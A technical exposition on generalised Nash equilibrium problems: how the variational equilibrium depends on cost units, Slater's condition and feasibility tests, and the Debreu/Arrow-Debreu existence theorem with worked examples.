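One can check the condition by adding the matrix of partial derivatives of F_r to its transpose. If the resulting matrix is positive definite everywhere on X, the condition holds. Roughly, each player's own action must affect their marginal cost more than the other players' actions do. For the machines, the matrix is diagonal with entries 4r_1 and 4r_2, so the condition holds for all positive weights.

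The machines have a continuum of generalised Nash equilibria. This is consistent with Rosen's theorem, which guarantees at most one normalised equilibrium for each choice of weights. The abstract of his paper refers to "a unique equilibrium point for every strictly concave game", which is easy to misread as ruling out multiple generalised equilibria when the constraints are shared.

The condition can hold for some weights and fail for others. Nabetani and colleagues discuss a two-player example from Harker in which player 1 has cost x_1² + (8/3)x_1x_2 − 34x_1 and player 2 has cost x_2² + (5/4)x_1x_2 − 24.25x_2. Each action lies between 0 and 10, and their sum may not exceed 15. With equal weights the matrix is only just positive definite, and if player 1's weight is doubled it no longer is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness, so the equilibrium may still be unique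 when the condition fails. Altman and colleagues describe a bidding game that has a unique equilibrium even though the matrix test fails for every choice of weights.

### Doubling one player's cost

Recording player 2's cost in a currency worth half as much doubles it to 2(x_2 − 1/2)². Player 2 still wants to be as close to 1/2 as the limit allows, so the best replies do not change, and the generalised Nash equilibria are still the profiles (a, 1 − a) with a between 1/2 and 1.

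But player 2's multiplier doubles to 4a − 2, which equals player 1's multiplier, 2(1 − a), at a = 2/3. The variational equilibrium therefore moves from (3/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/3), and the common multiplier rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Facchinei and Kanzow use this calculation to motivate Rosen's weights, since (2/3, 1/3) is the normalised equilibrium of the original game for the weights 1 and 2. Multiplying player 2's cost by 10 instead would raise player 2's share to 5/11, and larger factors bring it arbitrarily close to 1/2, player 2's preferred share. If an operator computes the variational equilibrium from the costs that players report, a player can benefit by exaggerating its costs.

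Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, trace the difference between generalised Nash and variational equilibria to the cost comparisons each involves. At a generalised Nash equilibrium, each player compares only their own costs, so any strictly increasing transformation of one player's cost leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. The variational equilibrium generally stays the same only if every player's cost is multiplied by the same factor, although adding a different constant to each cost doesn't change it. It therefore relies on the assumption that a saving of one unit counts the same whoever makes it, which social choice theorists call cardinal unit comparability. In the paper's main example, two identical electric cars share one unit of charging capacity and receive half each at the variational equilibrium. Tripling the first car's cost raises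 its share to about 0.66, although the set of generalised Nash equilibria stays the same.

This problem is less serious when the players' costs share a natural unit. If two firms both measure their losses in euros, there is no reason to double one firm's figures. But a driver's cost of starting the day with a half-charged battery has no natural unit, so whoever writes the cost function influences who gets the electricity.

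### The case for the variational equilibrium

Kulkarni's argument assumes an administrator who uses prices to bring about an equilibrium. To obtain (0.6, 0.4), the administrator has to charge 0.8 per unit to player 1 and 0.2 to player 2, which requires telling them apart. If the players are anonymous, the administrator can only charge a uniform price, and so can only bring about a variational equilibrium. The argument is convincing for a market with many unidentified buyers. It has less force for a grid operator who reads every household's meter, and none where a physical limit enforces the constraint without prices.

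A uniform price can also be efficient. If each player's cost depends only on their own action, the pseudo-gradient is the gradient of the total cost, so the variational equilibria are exactly the profiles that minimise the total cost over X. For the machines, the total is 1/8 at the variational equilibrium (3/4, 1/4) and 1/4 at either end of the range. For the two users who value a unit at 1 and 1,000, the only variational equilibrium gives everything to the user who values a unit at 1,000.

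This advantage disappears when players affect one another's costs directly. In a two-player version of an example by Kulkarni, user 1 gains 0.01 from each unit they consume. User 2 gains 0.02 from each unit they consume and 1 from each unit user 1 consumes. The variational equilibrium gives the single available unit to user 2, for a total gain of 0.02, although giving it to user 1 would yield 1.01. The pseudo-gradient contains only the effect of each player's action on their own cost, so user 2's benefit from user 1's consumption does not affect which equilibrium is selected.

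Facchinei and Kanzow offer a different argument, that variational equilibria are "more socially stable" because they withstand joint deviations as well as individual ones. At (0.6, 0.4), transferring 0.1 units to player 1 lowers player 1's cost from 0.16 to 0.09 and raises player 2's from 0.01 to 0.04. The total falls, so the profile does not withstand this joint deviation. But player 2 has no reason to agree to the transfer without compensation, and adding the two costs again assumes a common unit. It is hard to see why the possible transfer would make (0.6, 0.4) unstable among players who act alone.

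Ease of computation may well explain more of the concept's popularity than any of these arguments. Variational equilibria solve a variational inequality, which has a fixed feasible set and can be solved by many existing algorithms. Describing all the generalised Nash equilibria requires a quasi-variational inequality, in which the feasible set changes with the candidate solution and whose theory is much less developed. Tatarenko and colleagues also point to uniqueness, since there is exactly one variational equilibrium if the pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone, a somewhat stricter requirement than Rosen's condition with equal weights.

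Selecting the variational equilibrium is of little use if a game can have generalised Nash equilibria but no variational one. *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium* (Kulkarni and Shanbhag, 2012) gives conditions under which any game with a generalised Nash equilibrium also has a variational one, and in that case calls the variational equilibrium a refinement. The proof uses the Brouwer degree, an integer found by counting each solution of a system of equations as +1 or −1. If the degree is not zero, the system has a solution. The paper constructs one system for each type of equilibrium and shows that the two systems have the same degree.

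Some such conditions are necessary. Suppose that user 1 values each unit at 1, user 2 values each unit at 2, and together they may take at most one unit. Either may also feed in any amount, so x_i, the amount user i takes, can be negative without limit. Every profile with x_1 + x_2 = 1 is then a generalised Nash equilibrium. The users' multipliers on the shared constraint are 1 and 2 at all of these profiles, and a variational equilibrium requires them to be equal, so none exists. When the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that a variational equilibrium exists, but it gives the players no reason to select one.

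### Discarded equilibria and the problem of coordination

Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, doubt that variational equilibria deserve special attention, since they do not always have a clear advantage over other equilibria. Harker's example supports this doubt. Its only variational equilibrium is (5, 9), which leaves one of the 15 available units unused and gives the players costs of −25 and −81. The profile (10, 5) is also a generalised Nash equilibrium, with costs of about −106.7 and −33.8. Player 2 would prefer (5, 9), but the total cost is lower at (10, 5), about −140 instead of −106. An analyst who solves only the variational inequality would miss this second equilibrium. For this reason, Nabetani and colleagues solve a family of inequalities to find equilibria spread widely over the set.

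Without strict monotonicity, discarding all but the variational equilibria can still leave several. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proposes a second game among the players to choose between them.

A more basic difficulty is that the players' own incentives do not lead them to a common price. At (0.6, 0.4) each player is doing the best it can given the other's choice. To reach (3/4, 1/4), player 2 would have to give up 0.15 units and accept a higher cost. Hall and colleagues therefore describe equal multipliers as a criterion that a designer imposes rather than a consequence of individual optimisation. Decentralised algorithms still need a coordinator. The one in Flam and Ruszczynski's *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games* (2008) is designed to leave the players some freedom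 of choice, but it needs repeated coordination to enforce the shared limit.

An operator could provide that coordination by charging the price, but this changes the players' costs. At a price of 1/2, player 1 pays 3/8 for 3/4 of a unit and bears a total cost of 7/16, more than at any equilibrium of the game without charges. The operator can return the money as a fixed sum that does not depend on consumption, but how to divide it is another distributional question. The players must also take the price as given. Kulkarni cites a scheme in which users submit bids and receive capacity in proportion to them. If users anticipate how their own bids affect the price, up to a quarter of the achievable value can be lost.

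Hall and colleagues propose choosing a measure of fairness openly and then finding the generalised Nash equilibrium that scores best on it. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' savings relative to a benchmark. Take as the benchmark for the machines the profile (1/2, 0), where each player has the smallest amount that they receive at any equilibrium. Each player's benchmark cost is 1/4, so the product to maximise is

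(1/4 − (1 − a)²)(1/4 − (a − 1/2)²).

The maximum is at a = 3/4, the same profile as the variational equilibrium. Doubling player 2's cost doubles the second factor for every a, so the maximum does not move. The selection no longer depends on the units, but it still depends on the benchmark, which someone has to choose and justify.

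## What Slater's condition says about feasibility

Every rule for selecting an equilibrium requires the joint feasible set X to contain at least one profile. Authors often ensure this by assuming Slater's condition, which is a stronger requirement.

### Strictly feasible points

Let A be the set of all profiles in which every player's action lies in their local set, and let the shared constraints be g_1(x) ≤ 0, …, g_m(x) ≤ 0, with each g_j convex. Slater's condition holds if A contains a profile x̄ with

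g_j(x̄) < 0 for every j.

Such a profile is a Slater point. For the two machines on a line of capacity 1, the profile (0, 0) is a Slater point because g(0, 0) = −1. Its margin, the room left under the tightest constraint, is 1. The profile (1/2, 1/2) uses the whole capacity, so it is feasible but not a Slater point.

A Slater point satisfies all the constraints, so if one exists, X is non-empty. But X can be non-empty without a Slater point. In Osborne's example, the constraint x² ≤ 0 permits only x = 0, and there is no Slater point because x² is never negative.

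The condition goes back to *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited* (Slater, 2014), a reprint of a discussion paper that the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute, circulated in November 1950. Morton Slater was following up Kuhn and Tucker's work with a question about prices. He took two functions, the first non-negative wherever the second is, and asked when some non-negative multiple of the second stays at or below the first everywhere. For the single decision-maker, let the second function be the unused room under a limit, and the first the excess of the cost over the lowest permitted cost. The multiple is then a price at which the total bill never falls below that lowest cost. In Osborne's example no price works. Slater's condition excludes such cases and, as a by-product, implies that a feasible point exists.

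A function is affine if it is linear apart from a constant, as x_1 + x_2 − 1 is. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives a relaxed form of Slater's condition in which affine constraints need only hold, while the others must still hold strictly. In exchange, the point must lie in the relative interior of A. This means it is not on the edge of A, where the edge is defined relative to the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains A. For example, the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) has no interior in the plane, but its relative interior is the whole segment without its end points.

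If the local sets are intervals or boxes, their bounds are also affine and can be listed with the other constraints, which removes the requirement about the edge. So when every constraint in a game is affine, including the bounds, the relaxed form of Slater's condition requires only that a feasible profile exist.

The relaxed form can fail when a local set is curved. Suppose a player picks a point (u, v) in the disc of radius 1 around (0, 1), subject to v ≤ 0. The disc touches the line v = 0 only at (0, 0), so that is the only permitted choice. The constraint is affine and holds there, but the relaxed form fails because the point lies on the edge of the disc. For linear shared constraints, Tatarenko and colleagues therefore state that the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions describe the variational equilibrium without a Slater point if either A has only flat sides or some point in the relative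 interior of A satisfies the constraints.

### A test for the joint feasible set

Write G(x) for the largest of the values g_1(x), …, g_m(x). A profile in A is feasible exactly when G(x) ≤ 0, and it is a Slater point exactly when G(x) < 0. Minimising G over A therefore separates three cases:

- If the minimum is positive, X is empty.
- If it is zero, X is non-empty but contains no Slater point.
- If it is negative, the minimiser is a Slater point, and no other has a larger margin.

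This assumes that a minimum exists, which is true when A is non-empty and compact and the constraints are continuous. If A is not compact, there may be no minimum. For example, e^(−x) has infimum 0 on the real line but never reaches it, so no x satisfies e^(−x) ≤ 0.

To run the test, one adds a variable t and minimises it subject to g_j(x) ≤ t for every j, with x in A. This problem is convex whenever A and the g_j are convex, and any profile in A can serve as a starting point if t is large enough. If the only question is whether a Slater point exists, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution with negative t. Without convexity, even finding a feasible profile can be computationally intractable. For the relaxed form, one replaces the bound of 0 with t only in the curved constraints and leaves the affine ones unchanged.

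The test has to include all the constraints at once. Each of x − 1 ≤ 0 and 2 − x ≤ 0 can be satisfied strictly on its own, but no number satisfies both. The larger of the two left-hand sides is smallest at x = 3/2, where both equal 1/2. Here one can also prove infeasibility without a search, because x − 1 and 2 − x average 1/2 for every x, so at least one of them is always 1/2 or more.

Suppose 100 agents each use between 1 and 5 units of a resource with capacity C. The shared constraint is x_1 + … + x_100 − C ≤ 0. Its left-hand side has a minimum of 100 − C, reached when every agent uses 1 unit.

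| Capacity | Smallest constraint value | Joint feasible set | Slater point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | empty | none |
| 100 | 0 | only the profile in which everyone uses 1 | none |
| 120 | −20 | a continuum of profiles | everyone uses 1, with margin 20 |

With a capacity of 90, even the lowest possible total exceeds the limit by 10 units, so no equilibrium exists. With a capacity of 100, exactly one profile is feasible. It is a generalised Nash equilibrium whatever the agents' costs are, because no agent has another permitted action. The relaxed form of Slater's condition holds here because the limit and the bounds are affine.

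Feasibility at a capacity of 100 is fragile, though. If each agent's minimum use rises from 1 to 1.001, the smallest possible total is 100.1 and X is empty. A computer using rounded numbers may not be able to tell whether the smallest possible total equals the capacity or slightly exceeds it. With a capacity of 120, the capacity could fall by 20 units, or each agent's minimum could rise to 1.2, before the smallest possible total equalled the capacity.

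The size of the margin depends on the units. If the agents state the same limit as a cap of 1.2 on average use, the smallest constraint value is −0.2 instead of −20. Multiplying a constraint by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the three cases stay the same. But when one constraint is in kilowatts and another in degrees, the margin is a comparison of quantities with no common unit, and its size means little until someone chooses a scale for each.

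### Assuming more than feasibility

*Complexity guarantees for risk-neutral generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (2025) assumes Slater's condition "to ensure the existence" of an equilibrium. Its shared constraints are affine and its local sets are compact and convex, so a non-empty X would be enough for existence. For example, the agents with capacity 100 have an equilibrium but no Slater point. The paper later uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which are a better reason to assume a constraint qualification.

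Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning*, impose Slater's condition on a joint set with linear constraints. They don't separately assume that the set is non-empty, and they don't need to, since Slater's condition implies it. But a reader can't tell from the assumption which results depend on slack in the constraints and which depend only on feasibility.

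In their November 2026 paper, Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad treat feasibility separately from Slater's condition. Their basic assumption on the game, which includes a non-empty X, guarantees exactly one variational equilibrium when the pseudo-gradient is strongly monotone. They introduce Slater's condition later, as one way to guarantee multipliers and an error bound (a bound on a profile's distance from X in terms of how badly it violates the constraints). The condition is sufficient for these but not necessary. When the constraints are linear and the local sets are flat-sided, multipliers and an error bound exist even without a Slater point, as in the example of the agents with capacity 100.

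The separate assumptions are more useful to someone analysing a particular system. An engineer who reads Slater's condition as part of the existence result might wrongly conclude that a network with no spare capacity has no equilibrium. An engineer could also make the opposite mistake of finding one feasible profile and then applying a theorem that requires slack.

### One set, two descriptions

Slater's condition is about the functions g_j, and X alone does not determine whether it holds. The constraints

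x ≤ 0 and max(0, x)² ≤ 0

permit the same numbers, namely zero and everything below it. Both left-hand sides are convex functions. With the first, x = −1 is a Slater point. With the second there is none, because a square is never negative.

Slater's condition requires more than a feasible set with a non-empty interior relative to its affine hull, the smallest flat that contains it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives this common geometric reading, but every non-empty convex set in finitely many dimensions has a non-empty relative interior, even a single point. Taken literally, the reading would reduce Slater's condition to non-emptiness, and x² ≤ 0 would satisfy it even though no x makes x² < 0.

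Having an interior in the ordinary sense is not equivalent to Slater's condition either. The set of numbers with max(0, x)² ≤ 0 has an interior, but Slater's condition fails because the left side is never negative. *A distributed primal-dual algorithm for computation of generalized Nash equilibria* (Yi and Pavel, 2017) treats Slater's condition and an interior point of X as the same assumption. Its shared constraints are affine, and for these an interior point does imply Slater's condition. An affine function that isn't constant can always increase a little from an interior point, so it can't already be at its limit there. However, Slater's condition can hold when X has no interior. If a household must draw exactly 10 units over two hours, its local set is a line segment in the plane, so X has no interior even if the shared line has plenty of spare capacity in both hours.

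In a game, rewriting a constraint leaves the equilibria alone. If the 100 agents replace their limit of 120 by

max(0, x_1 + … + x_100 − 120)² ≤ 0,

then X, the reply sets and the generalised Nash equilibria are all the same as before. The feasibility test, however, now gives 0 instead of −20. A zero therefore means that the constraints as written have no slack, and it can be worth looking for a better way to write them. Functions of this kind occur naturally as penalties. Tatarenko and colleagues use one whose minimisers over the local sets are exactly the profiles in X, but they state Slater's condition for the original constraints.

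Rewriting a constraint can also make it satisfy the relaxed form of Slater's condition. For example, x² ≤ 0 can be replaced by the pair x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0. The pair also permits only x = 0, and it satisfies the relaxed form because both of its constraints are affine.

Convexity of the functions matters as well as convexity of the set. *On representations of the feasible set in convex optimization* (2009) studies convex sets whose constraint functions need not be convex. An example is x³ ≤ 0, which also describes x ≤ 0. It has a Slater point, x = −1, but the slope of x³ at 0 is zero, so the objective −x has no multiplier there, as with x² ≤ 0. The paper therefore adds a nondegeneracy assumption, which rules out a zero gradient where a constraint holds with equality. Convex constraints with a Slater point always satisfy this assumption, because a convex function with zero gradient at a point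 has its minimum there, and if that minimum is 0, the function is never negative and there is no Slater point.

### Equality constraints

A power system has to balance, so its producers may face an equation instead of an upper limit. The equation h(x) = 0 is equivalent to the two inequalities h(x) ≤ 0 and −h(x) ≤ 0, but no profile satisfies both strictly. The larger of h(x) and −h(x) is |h(x)|, so the feasibility test can never give a negative number. Slater's condition in its original form therefore fails for every problem with an equation, however much slack the other constraints have.

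The usual remedy is to treat the equations separately from the inequalities. In Boyd and Vandenberghe, a strictly feasible point satisfies the linear equations exactly and the inequalities strictly. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021), which studies how hard it is to compute equilibria, defines a similar "explicit Slater condition". It bounds every variable between −R and R and requires a point strictly inside these bounds that satisfies all the equations and satisfies every inequality strictly. It also requires the equations to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the same equation appeared twice, raising one copy's multiplier and lowering the other's by the same amount would have no effect, so the multipliers could grow without bound.

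The equations must be affine for X to be convex in general. For example, the function x² − 1 is convex, but the equation x² − 1 = 0 holds only at −1 and 1, not at the points between them.

Suppose the 100 agents are producers who can each supply between 1 and 5 units and must together supply exactly 120. If each supplies 1.2, the equation holds and every output is strictly inside its range, so this point is strictly feasible in the adapted sense. If they must instead supply exactly 100, each can supply only 1, the lower bound. The explicit condition then fails, but the relaxed form still holds because all the constraints are affine.

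When the shared constraint is an equation, the other producers' outputs determine each producer's own. If the others supply 118, the last one has to supply 2. There is a continuum of feasible profiles, but no producer can deviate alone from any of them, so every feasible profile is a generalised Nash equilibrium, whatever the costs.

### Joint and individual feasibility

If an upper limit of 120 replaces the equation, the plan in which everyone uses 1 unit is a Slater point. It is a plan for all 100 agents together, so it does not guarantee that each agent has a permitted action whatever the others do. If 99 of them use S units in total, the last agent's reply set runs from 1 to the smaller of 5 and 120 − S, so it is empty when S exceeds 119.

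If S is below 119, the last agent can use 1 unit and leave some capacity spare. If S is exactly 119, the reply set contains only the number 1, and choosing it exhausts the capacity. If S is above 119, the reply set is empty. This happens even if each of the others uses only 1.21 units, because S is then 119.79 and the last agent cannot obtain the minimum of 1. If the agents arrive one after another and each takes 5 units while any remain, the first 24 use all the capacity and the other 76 get nothing.

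At a feasible profile, each player's reply set contains at least their current action, so it is not empty. But a reply set can be empty when several players' separate choices lead out of X. This possibility also matters in proofs that consider replies to every combination of local actions, as Debreu's does.

A player can also be left with no permitted reply for reasons other than overuse. In an example from Jordan and Kamgarpour, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the product (x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2) must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. At (3/4, 3/4) the product is 1/16, so both constraints hold strictly. But if player 1 chooses 1/2, the product is 0 for every x_2, and player 2 has no permitted reply. Player 1 can restore player 2's options by moving far enough in either direction. The joint feasible set has two separate pieces, so the game is not jointly convex.

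A stronger, player-by-player version of Slater's condition rules out empty reply sets. It requires that for every player i, and for every combination x_-i of actions from the others' local sets, player i has an action y_i in A_i with

g_j(y_i, x_-i) < 0 for every constraint j that applies to player i.

When all the constraints are shared, this condition implies the joint one, because any such y_i forms a Slater point with x_-i. The converse is false, and the agents with capacity 120 are a counterexample. Any 99 of them can use up to 495, so the last one always has a strictly feasible reply only if the capacity exceeds 496. All 100 can use at most 500, so the stronger condition holds only when the limit hardly restricts the agents. The two machines satisfy it at any capacity because their local sets are unbounded, so each can feed in enough to offset whatever the other draws.

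Cenedese, Belgioioso and colleagues (2020), in *An asynchronous distributed and scalable generalized Nash equilibrium seeking algorithm*, assume that the set X_i(x_-i) satisfies Slater's condition, but don't specify for which x_-i. If they mean every combination of local actions, the assumption excludes the agents with capacity 120. They use the assumption to obtain multipliers at an equilibrium, and it would be enough for the condition to hold at that equilibrium.

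Imposing it there is still restrictive when the shared constraint is curved. Suppose two players share the constraint x_1² + x_2² − 1 ≤ 0. The profile (0, 0) is a Slater point with margin 1. But if player 2 chooses 1, player 1's constraint becomes x_1² ≤ 0, which has no Slater point, and the relaxed form does not apply because the constraint isn't affine. A joint Slater point therefore does not guarantee each player a Slater point in their own problem, even at feasible profiles.

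The player-by-player version suits constrained Markov games, where the players jointly influence a random process over time and each has bounds on their own expected costs or rewards. These constraints are usually not shared. In *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023), Slater's condition requires that, whatever policies the others choose, each player has a policy that strictly satisfies their own constraints. The paper concludes that no reply set is empty. It also uses the strictness to show that when the others change their policies slightly, a player still has permitted replies close to the earlier ones.

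*Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) distinguishes the usual Slater condition for constrained games from a stronger uniform one, which requires that a player can satisfy the constraints by the same positive margin whatever the others do. If the local sets are compact and the constraints are continuous, the usual condition implies the uniform one, because the best margin a player can secure varies continuously with the others' actions and so has a positive minimum.

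An even stronger condition requires a single action that strictly satisfies a player's constraints whatever the other players do. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) calls this the strong Slater condition and imposes it on one of two players. The other player doesn't need it, because that player's constraints are linear and depend only on their own strategy. Under a capacity limit, the strong condition adds nothing, because using the minimum is always the safest reply. It does matter for two robots on a track of length 1 that must stay within 1/4 of each other to keep radio contact. The second robot can always go where the first one is, which leaves a margin of 1/4, but the strong condition fails because no fixed position is within 1/4 of both ends of the track.

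## When an equilibrium exists

A game can have feasible profiles, and even Slater points, without having a generalised Nash equilibrium. For example, the two countries with separate pollution limits could both have met them by burning little, but their game had no equilibrium. Two classical theorems give conditions under which an equilibrium exists. The first, due to Debreu and to Arrow and Debreu, places conditions on each player's reply set and also covers constraints that are not shared. The second, Rosen's theorem for jointly convex games, places conditions on X. Slater's condition helps to verify the conditions on reply sets, but it is not needed for Rosen's theorem.

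### The theorem of Debreu and of Arrow and Debreu

Debreu's 1952 theorem allows sets of a rather general shape. Arrow and Debreu state the special case with convex sets as a lemma, and most later authors use that version. In the cost-minimising form that Facchinei and Kanzow give, a generalised Nash equilibrium exists if, for every player i,

- the local set A_i is non-empty, convex and compact;
- for every combination x_-i of actions from the others' local sets, the reply set X_i(x_-i) is a non-empty, convex and compact subset of A_i;
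- X_i(x_-i) varies continuously with x_-i;
- the cost J_i is continuous in the profile and quasi-convex in x_i.

A function is quasi-convex if, for every number α, the points where it is at most α form a convex set. Every convex function is quasi-convex, and so are some non-convex functions, such as the square root of |x|. Quasi-convexity is enough to make the set of best replies convex, because the best replies are the permitted actions whose cost is at most the lowest attainable cost.

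Without compact local sets, the conclusion can fail even for well-behaved costs. In an example from Facchinei and Kanzow, two players choose any real numbers, with costs x_1²/2 − x_1x_2 and x_2²/2 − (x_1 + 1)x_2. Player 1's best reply is to match player 2, and player 2's is to exceed player 1 by 1, so no profile satisfies both. If each number must lie between 0 and 10, (10, 10) is an equilibrium. The conclusion can also fail without quasi-convexity. Suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and player 1 wants to be as far from player 2 as possible, while player 2 wants to be as close to player 1 as possible. Player 1 always moves to an end of the interval, player 2 follows, and player 1 then prefers the other end, so no equilibrium exists.

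The condition on reply sets is the most restrictive. It must hold for every combination of actions in the other agents' local sets, including combinations that already violate the constraints. The example with 100 agents and a capacity of 120 fails it, because 99 of the agents can use up the capacity and leave none for the last.

### Upper and lower semicontinuity

A reply set can change abruptly in two ways, by gaining actions or by losing them. Write z for the other players' actions x_-i. The map X_i is upper semicontinuous at z if, for every open set V that contains X_i(z), there is a neighbourhood U of z such that

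X_i(z′) ⊆ V for every z′ in U.

In words, a small change in the others' actions cannot suddenly give player i permitted actions far from the old ones.

The map is lower semicontinuous at z if, for every permitted action y in X_i(z) and every sequence z^1, z^2, … that converges to z, there are actions y^k in X_i(z^k) such that

y^k → y as k → ∞.

This means that if the others' actions change slightly, each action that was permitted before still has a permitted action close to it. A map is continuous if it has both properties.

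For example, a map might permit the interval [0, 1] when z = 0 and only the action 0 for every other z. This map is upper semicontinuous at z = 0, since moving away from that point adds no actions, but it is not lower semicontinuous there, since the action 1 disappears. If the two sets are swapped, the map is lower but not upper semicontinuous at z = 0.

If the constraint functions are continuous and the local set is compact, X_i is upper semicontinuous. Suppose that g_j(y^k, z^k) ≤ 0 for every k, and that y^k and z^k converge to y and z. Since g_j is continuous, g_j(y, z) ≤ 0. The graph of X_i, the set of all pairs (z, y) with y permitted at z, is therefore closed, and when the local set is compact, a closed graph implies upper semicontinuity. Lower semicontinuity has to be proved separately. Arrow and Debreu use "continuous" to mean only lower semicontinuity and list the closed graph as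 a further condition.

### The fixed-point argument

Let B_i(x_-i) be player i's set of best replies, and let B(x) contain every profile that combines one best reply from each player. A generalised Nash equilibrium is then a fixed point of B, meaning a profile x that belongs to B(x).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem of 1941 gives conditions under which such a point exists. Let K be a non-empty, compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions, and let F assign to each point of K a non-empty, closed, convex subset of K. If F is upper semicontinuous, then some x in K belongs to F(x). Debreu (1975) describes the theorem as the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics and traces it to a lemma that John von Neumann used in a model of economic growth.

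To see how the conditions work together, let K be the interval [0, 1], and let F(x) be {1} for x < 1/2 and {0} for x > 1/2. No point other than 1/2 is fixed. At x = 1/2, upper semicontinuity requires F(1/2) to contain both 0 and 1, and convexity then requires it to contain every number between them, including 1/2, so 1/2 is a fixed point.

To apply the theorem to B, one has to show that B is upper semicontinuous. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, set out the proof so as to show exactly where it uses the lower semicontinuity of the reply sets. Suppose that y^k is a best reply to z^k for every k, and that y^k → y and z^k → z. The limit y is permitted at z because the graph of X_i is closed. To show that it is a best reply, take any other permitted action w in X_i(z). Lower semicontinuity supplies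 actions w^k that are permitted at z^k and converge to w. Since y^k is a best reply to z^k,

J_i(y^k, z^k) ≤ J_i(w^k, z^k),

and letting k grow gives J_i(y, z) ≤ J_i(w, z). As w was arbitrary, y is a best reply to z.

Without lower semicontinuity, an action w might be permitted at z even though no action close to w is permitted at any z^k. Each y^k could then be the best action in the small set permitted at z^k, while the limit of the y^k is far from the best in the larger set permitted at z.

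### Mixing in a Slater point

A strictly feasible action is enough to prove lower semicontinuity. Suppose that A_i is convex and that finitely many continuous functions g_j, each convex in player i's own action, define the reply set. Suppose also that at z player i has a Slater point s with margin m > 0, meaning that s lies in A_i and g_j(s, z) ≤ −m for every j.

Take any permitted action y, including one that uses up a constraint completely, and mix a small proportion t of s into it. The mixture (1 − t)y + ts lies in A_i. By convexity,

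g_j((1 − t)y + ts, z) ≤ (1 − t)g_j(y, z) + t g_j(s, z) ≤ −tm.

The mixture is therefore strictly feasible, with a margin of at least tm. Since the g_j are continuous and there are finitely many of them, it remains feasible when the others' actions change slightly. So for any sequence z^k that converges to z, we can let t go to 0 slowly enough that the mixture stays feasible at z^k from some k onwards. Because t goes to 0, these mixtures converge to y, as lower semicontinuity requires.

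For example, if the shared constraint is x_1² + x_2² − 1 ≤ 0 and player 2 chooses 0.6, player 1 can choose at most 0.8, and the action 0 is a Slater point with margin 0.64. If player 2's action increases at all, 0.8 is no longer feasible for player 1. Moving a tenth of the way from 0.8 to the Slater point gives 0.72, which remains feasible until player 2's action reaches about 0.69.

The argument needs a Slater point in player i's own problem at the given z, and a joint Slater point for the whole game does not always provide one. Under the player-by-player version of Slater's condition, every player has such a point whatever the others do, which guarantees two of the theorem's conditions, non-empty reply sets and continuity. Facchinei and Kanzow remark that for inequality constraints the semicontinuity requirements are reasonably mild conditions on the functions. That is fair for semicontinuity,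 but it does not cover the requirement that every reply set be non-empty.

Continuity can hold without a Slater point. If player 2 in the last example can choose at most 1, then at x_2 = 1 player 1's only permitted action is 0 and there is no Slater point. The reply set does not shrink suddenly, because 0 stays permitted when player 2 chooses less than 1.

### A budget that jumps

The consumers in Arrow and Debreu's economy can lose their Slater point when a price falls to zero. Suppose that a consumer owns one unit of good 1 and nothing else, and can consume between 0 and 5 units of each of two goods. The prices are e for good 1 and 1 − e for good 2. The consumer's income is e, the value of the unit they own, so consumption (c_1, c_2) must satisfy

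e c_1 + (1 − e)c_2 − e ≤ 0.

If e is above 0, the consumer can afford at most 1 unit of good 1, however low the price, because their income falls in proportion to the price. If e is 0, their income is zero but good 1 is free, so they can choose the plan (5, 0), which is at least 4 units away from every plan they can afford when e is above 0. The reply set is upper but not lower semicontinuous at e = 0.

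For positive e, consuming nothing is a Slater point with margin e. At e = 0, the constraint becomes c_2 ≤ 0, which no plan can satisfy strictly.

The constraint is linear in the consumer's own plan, so the relaxed form of Slater's condition holds even at e = 0, and the consumer's problem has multipliers there. The mixing proof still does not apply, because it needs strict inequality. The price-setter changes the coefficients of the constraint, whereas under a fixed capacity limit the other players' actions change only how much capacity is left. As a result, the set of affordable plans can suddenly expand at a limiting price.

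Adding a second consumer produces an economy without an equilibrium. Suppose the first consumer wants only good 1, while the second owns one unit of each good and wants only good 2. The economy has two units of good 1 and one unit of good 2 in total.

- If e lies strictly between 0 and 1, the second consumer sells their unit of good 1 and can afford 1/(1 − e) units of good 2, which is more than the single unit available.
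- If e = 1, good 2 is free and the second consumer asks for 5 units.
- If e = 0, good 1 is free and the first consumer asks for 5 units, although there are only 2.

At every price, demand exceeds supply in some market. Written as a game with a price-setter, the economy meets every condition of the existence theorem except lower semicontinuity, which fails only for the first consumer's budget set and only at e = 0. The second consumer's income is always 1, so consuming nothing is a Slater point for them at every price. The reply sets are non-empty, convex and compact, and the payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave (the counterpart of quasi-convexity when players maximise).

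The cap of 5 units also has a counterpart in Arrow and Debreu's proof. Their model does not bound the options of consumers and firms, so the existence theorem does not apply directly. Arrow and Debreu first show that limited resources keep every attainable plan within some bounded region, and then confine all choices to a cube larger than that region.

### The assumption on endowments

Arrow and Debreu rule out the jump with their assumption IV.a, which requires that each consumer could live feasibly on their own initial stock and still have a positive amount of every good left to sell. Prices are non-negative and add up to 1, so at least one is positive and the surplus always has a positive value. At any prices, then, the consumer has a feasible plan that costs strictly less than their income. That plan is a Slater point. Arrow and Debreu mix a cheaper plan into one that spends the whole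 income to prove that the budget set is continuous.

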